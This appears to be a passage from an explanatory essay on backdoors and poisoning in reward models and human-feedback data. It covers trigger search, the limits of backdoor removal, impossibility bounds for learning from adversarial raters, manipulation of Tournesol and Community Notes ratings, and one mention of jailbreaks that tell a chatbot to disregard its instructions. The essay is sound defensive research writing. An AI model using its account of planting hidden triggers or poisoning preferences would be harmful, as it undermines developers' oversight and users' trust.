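The trigger should be easier to find in a reward model than in a chatbot, because adding it has a clear effect, reversing the model's preferences. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so trying each one on 100 pairs of responses would require 6.4 million scores, which is feasible. Trying every sequence of two tokens would require about 200 billion. An ordinary sentence, like the one Sanderson and colleagues used, is far too long to find this way, so a defender has to use the model's gradients to guide the search.

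Finding an input that reverses a reward model's preferences doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a backdoored reward model that reverses its preferences when a single meaningless token appears, but it also describes reversing a reward model's preferences by slightly paraphrasing a response or adding a stock phrase to it. Honest training can leave weaknesses of this kind, which makes it harder to tell an attack from an ordinary flaw. A developer should fix them either way, since a policy could learn to exploit them.

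*Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses sparse autoencoders to detect and correct these reversals inside the model. But a developer would probably need inputs that set off a backdoor to find the features responsible for it, so a backdoor with an undiscovered trigger could survive the repair. The other ways of removing backdoors also have gaps. Clean preference training works mainly on jailbreaks, and Tong and colleagues did not test their averaging of two judges against a prepared attacker.

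Repairing a reward model does not fix a policy already trained on it. The developer has to retrain the policy from a checkpoint saved before the poisoning affected it, and may not know which checkpoint that is.

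## Whether values can be learned safely from a crowd with adversaries in it

Every defence for preference data has gaps, and some researchers argue that better engineering can't close all of them. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) makes the most general argument of this kind. Large models learn from huge numbers of different people, and some of the accounts are fake. An attacker can behave so much like an honest person with unusual views that no method can tell them apart.

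### Two crowds that look the same

Suppose 100 people rate an answer from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The developer knows that ten of them are dishonest, but not which ten. Ninety people give −1 and ten give 1. If the ten high ratings are all fake, the honest average is −1. But the high ratings could also come from an honest minority, with the ten dishonest people among the ninety who gave −1. In that case the honest ratings are 80 of −1 and ten of 1, which average −0.78.

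The ratings are the same in both cases, so any method has to give the same answer in both. The safest answer is −0.89, which is halfway between the two true values and wrong by 0.11 either way. As with Kearns and Li's limit, collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't reduce the error.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove this for people who each contribute a vector, or list of numbers. If f of N people are dishonest and nobody's vector is longer than Δ, no method can guarantee an error below

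f Δ / (N − f)

In the example, this is 10/90, or about 0.11. The result matters for AI because training repeatedly averages changes computed from different people's data, and each change has one number per parameter. A method that could resist attackers on every learning problem would also have to estimate an average despite them.

### Checking the figure of a million

El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a model that has 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in every thousand. They say the squared error can't be made smaller than 10⁶. The calculation is

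(1/999)² × 10¹² ≈ 10⁶

This calculation uses a sharper version of the theorem, from a footnote. The main version gives half as much, about 500,000. The calculation also assumes that Δ² equals the number of parameters, which means honest people can differ by about 1 on every parameter.

The number of parameters matters only through Δ. If honest people differed on just a few parameters, adding more would not raise the bound. Disagreement is the real obstacle. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can be made secure if most people are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same distribution. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) shows how disagreement lowers the share of attackers that any method can tolerate, from one half to

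1 / (2 + B²)

where B measures how quickly honest participants' disagreement grows as the average change they call for gets larger. When B is 1, the limit is a third. When B is 2, it is a sixth.

A squared error of a million, summed over a trillion parameters, corresponds to an error of 1,000. An honest person's vector can be a million long, so the error is 0.1% of that length, the same as the attackers' share of the users. Plain averaging gets close to the limit if the developer rejects any vector longer than Δ, because the attackers can then move the average by at most 2Δf/N, about twice the lower bound. The theorem therefore means that attackers who pass as honest get roughly the influence that the same number of honest people would have, which is a minor problem if they hold 0.1% of the accounts but a serious one at 20%.

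However, the attackers can concentrate their influence on a single parameter. If the developer limits only the total length of a vector, each attacker can put a million into that parameter and shift its average by 1,000. If the developer also limits every parameter to between −1 and 1, the shift is at most 0.002. The added limit doesn't alter honest people's contributions as long as they fall within it.

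Stronger assumptions about honest people give stronger guarantees. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) describes efficient methods that tolerate a constant share of corrupted data in any number of dimensions, provided that the honest data follow a suitable distribution. But this kind of assumption excludes the case behind the theorem, in which an honest minority is far from everyone else, as people with rare needs or views may be.

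### Whether the error becomes bad behaviour

The distance between two neural networks' parameters is a poor measure of how differently they behave. Many changes to the parameters have almost no effect, while others create a backdoor, so the theorem doesn't show that a poisoned model would behave badly.

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proved something closer to that for linear and logistic regression. The training in the proof uses robust averages, which limit how hard any one example can pull on the model. The attackers can nevertheless choose any model they like and make training stay there once it arrives, if

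D ≥ 169 H² / P²

where D is the number of parameters, H the number of honest examples and P the number of poisoned ones. In a model with many parameters, honest examples pull in nearly random directions and mostly cancel out, so their combined pull is only about H/√D. The attackers can all pull the same way. With one poisoned example per 100 honest ones, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters.

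The proof assumes that honest examples are spread evenly in all directions, which real data are not. It also doesn't show that training would reach the attackers' model, and at 1.7 million parameters its other conditions require more than 70 billion honest examples. But Hoang's simulations showed damage with far fewer examples. Two poisoned examples among 5,002 greatly harmed a linear regression protected by a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values. Adding parameters improved the models at first, then made them worse.

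An annotator who only chooses between responses is much weaker than an attacker who designs whole examples. Hoang estimates that flipping labels does √D times less harm, where D is the number of model parameters, so it does a thousand times less harm to a model with a million parameters.

Hoang leaves neural networks as an open question, and extra parameters may help them. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) showed that training can reach the best solution despite attackers when a model has enough parameters. A large model can fit every honest participant's data at once, so their disagreement disappears at that solution. This works when people ask different questions, but it can't work when they want opposite answers to the same question, unless the model can tell those people apart.

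### Learning less, from people the developer knows

The bound is mild when a developer learns only one quantity, such as the reward gap between two answers on a scale from −1 to 1. If 0.1% of raters are malicious, the unavoidable error is 0.001, which changes the odds between the two answers by about 1% when the drift penalty β is 0.1. If 10% are malicious, the error is 0.11, which can triple the odds at the same penalty.

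The bound also assumes that the developer can't identify a single honest person. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) finds that carefully checking a small part of the data can show which of several possible answers is right. In the 100-person example, suppose the developer also collects ratings from 40 randomly picked people who are known to be honest. If the high ratings were all fake, all 40 will give −1. If the high ratings came from an honest minority, one honest person in nine gives a 1, and the chance that all 40 give −1 is less than 1%.

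Collecting forty checked ratings takes little work for one question but a great deal for the thousands of questions that a chatbot's values involve. Checking raters' identities is also easier than checking their honesty. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call for a system that gives every person a unique digital identifier. This would stop one person from posing as a thousand, but that person could still lie.

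### What a median protects and whom it ignores

A developer can also limit how much each person can change the result. Suppose five honest people score a video 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and an attacker adds a score of −100. The mean falls from 4 to −13.3, but the median only falls from 4 to 3.5.

The median does worse when people are divided. If six people give a video 0 and five give it 10, the median is 0, just as it would be if the five had not voted. Adding two fake accounts that vote 10 moves the median to 10 but raises the mean only from 4.5 to 5.4.

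Karimireddy and colleagues found the same weakness when they trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. The images were spread over 20 or 25 computers, and each computer held different digits. In one test there were no attackers, but some digits were much rarer than others. In another, five of the 25 computers were malicious and simply copied an honest one, so no filter could have identified them. The table shows the model's accuracy:

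| How the server combined the updates | Rare digits, no attackers | Five computers copy an honest one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Median of each parameter | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Average with a limit on each update | 98.8% | 91.5% |

In the test without attackers, the models trained with medians learned only the two or three most common digits. A plain average keeps the minority's input, but a single attacker can ruin it by sending an enormous number. An average with a limit on the size of each update avoids both problems here.

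Attackers who can change only labels are less able to send extreme updates. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, proved that a plain average has a smaller error against such attackers than the leading robust methods, provided that honest participants' data differ enough. Many annotators can change only labels, so a developer who switches to medians to protect preference data could make the result less accurate and also silence minorities.

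### Tournesol's voting rules

Tournesol is a website where people compare YouTube videos and say which ones should be recommended more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes how the site turns these comparisons into scores. The system learns each person's preferences separately before combining them, so someone who compares one video hundreds of times doesn't get hundreds of votes on it.

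The defence against fake accounts starts by giving full trust, a score of 1, to users who confirm an email address at a domain where nobody can easily open many accounts, such as who.int. Trusted users can vouch for others, but they pass on only part of their trust. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person gives that person 0.13, and one who vouches for five people gives each of them 0.08. The total trust a user can create by vouching for fake accounts is at most four times the user's own, however many accounts there are and however they vouch for each other.

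Tournesol's users wanted untrusted people to have a say too, so the system gives them votes but limits the total. For each video, these extra votes can total at most 2 plus 10% of the combined trust of everyone who rated it. If 30 fully trusted people and 1,000 fake accounts with no trust rate a video, the fake accounts share five votes.

The rule is weaker for videos that few people have rated. If a video has two trusted raters, the fake accounts share 2.2 votes, enough to outvote them. Videos with so few raters may be common, because Tournesol's 190,000 comparisons cover 35,000 videos, or about 11 comparisons per video. Another rule limits the damage by letting each full vote move a score by at most 0.1 before the site converts the score to a scale from −100 to 100. The fake accounts could therefore lift a video from 0 to at most about 21.

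Hoang and colleagues tested the system with simulated attackers. A tighter limit on each vote made the scores more resistant to attack, while a looser one made them more accurate when most users were trustworthy. They assumed in the simulation that everyone with a trusted email address was honest.

### When consensus becomes a veto

Tournesol also favours videos that nearly everyone likes by scoring each one at about the 20th percentile of its votes instead of the median. This makes it hard for a faction to promote a video but easier to demote one. Suppose 85 people give a video 10 and 15 give it 0. Without Tournesol's other limits, seven more zeros would bring the score down to 0, whereas bringing the median down to 0 would take 71.

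Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, publishes a note under a misleading post only if people with different leanings find the note helpful. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's public code on simulated ratings. When about 20% of the raters worked together, they blocked every helpful note with the slant they targeted, without affecting notes with the opposite slant. When honest raters were polarised or chose notes by their slant, as few as 5% of raters working together could block 90% of the targeted notes.

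The system removes raters who often disagree with its decisions. But once about 12% of raters were indiscriminately marking down helpful notes, they had changed the decisions themselves, so the filter no longer removed them.

Even without attackers, requiring agreement left 30–40% of helpful notes unpublished under the most favourable realistic conditions. In a smaller test where every rater judged every note, the figure was 1.3%, so a shortage of ratings probably explains much of the loss.

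### Making honesty worthwhile

Some raters lie to get a result they prefer. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for training methods that remove this incentive. In one of their examples, one labeller cares only about detail and another only about politeness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on politeness. If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first labeller's real benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

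A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k labellers, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy, so 40 labellers could get only a fortieth of the possible benefit in the worst case. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which says that a strategyproof rule either follows one fixed voter or chooses between two fixed options.

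Their compromise is to learn a separate reward for each labeller, take the median weight of each feature, and choose the policy that does best under cautious estimates. Under some restrictive assumptions, the gain from lying shrinks as each labeller supplies more comparisons. The policy also approaches the best one, with a shortfall of at most roughly

√(d/k) + k √(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per labeller. If the constants and other factors are ignored, 1,000 labellers and ten features would require a billion comparisons per labeller to bring each term down to 0.1. The method may need far fewer in practice, but the guarantee isn't much use to a developer.

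Here too, taking the median can discard a minority's preferences. If 5% of labellers need answers that work with a screen reader and the rest don't care, the median weight on that feature is zero.

Other researchers have designed payments that make honest labelling the most profitable choice, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical. The payments would also do little to stop someone who earns more from promoting a product than from labelling. A strategyproof method has a related limit, because a rater with hostile preferences can report them honestly.

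Developers can also select raters by checking their work. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) describes a method that sends suspicious majority answers to a trusted checker. Dishonest raters then have to label correctly or be removed. On disputed questions, though, the method would remove honest dissenters, as other filters do.

### Adding written principles

A developer can use written principles as a second source of values, since fake accounts can't outvote them. Principles can also protect a minority from both attackers and honest majorities, for example by ruling out demeaning answers no matter how many people like them.

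Developers can give a model written principles by placing them as instructions before the user's message. El-Mhamdi and colleagues criticise this method because simple jailbreaks, such as asking the chatbot to disregard the instructions, had worked. They were writing about early chatbots. Developers now also train models on written principles, but a poisoned AI judge can misapply even good ones.

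Ordinary software can enforce some limits without interpreting them, such as stopping an agent from spending more than $100 without approval, whatever values the agent has learned. A rule against defamation needs someone or something to decide what counts as defamatory. Fixed limits are therefore most useful for agents' actions and least useful for opinions and advice, where poisoned preferences are hardest to spot. Written principles also give power to whoever writes them, although outsiders can see and challenge the text.

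### The best case for learning from people

Defenders of bottom-up training can accept the impossibility theorem and still reject the conclusion drawn from it. The theorem's standard is an exact account of honest opinion, which elections don't provide either. If 0.1% of voters are dishonest and everybody has one vote, they can change only extremely close results. On those questions, almost half of the honest voters wanted the other answer anyway, and a chatbot can present both views instead of picking one.

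Replacing the crowd with a few experts or authors doesn't prevent dishonest influence, since an attacker then has fewer people to bribe or pressure. El-Mhamdi and colleagues still call for large, secure public datasets of human judgements, and they mention Tournesol's approach with approval.

The case that values can be learned safely from a crowd is strongest for a system that verifies its raters, picks them at random and caps each person's influence. Raters would judge only answers to the developer's own prompts, so that they couldn't insert new triggers, and fixed limits would cover the most dangerous actions. Such a system would cost much more than collecting ratings through a thumbs-up button, but an attacker would have to recruit real people in proportion to the influence they wanted.

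The case for learning values from a crowd is weakest on questions that few people rate, where adversaries who make up 0.1% of all raters could be most of the voters. A developer could ignore the votes on a question until, say, 100 verified people have answered it. But a question that matters only to a small group might never get that many answers, and the group would have to rely on the written principles instead.
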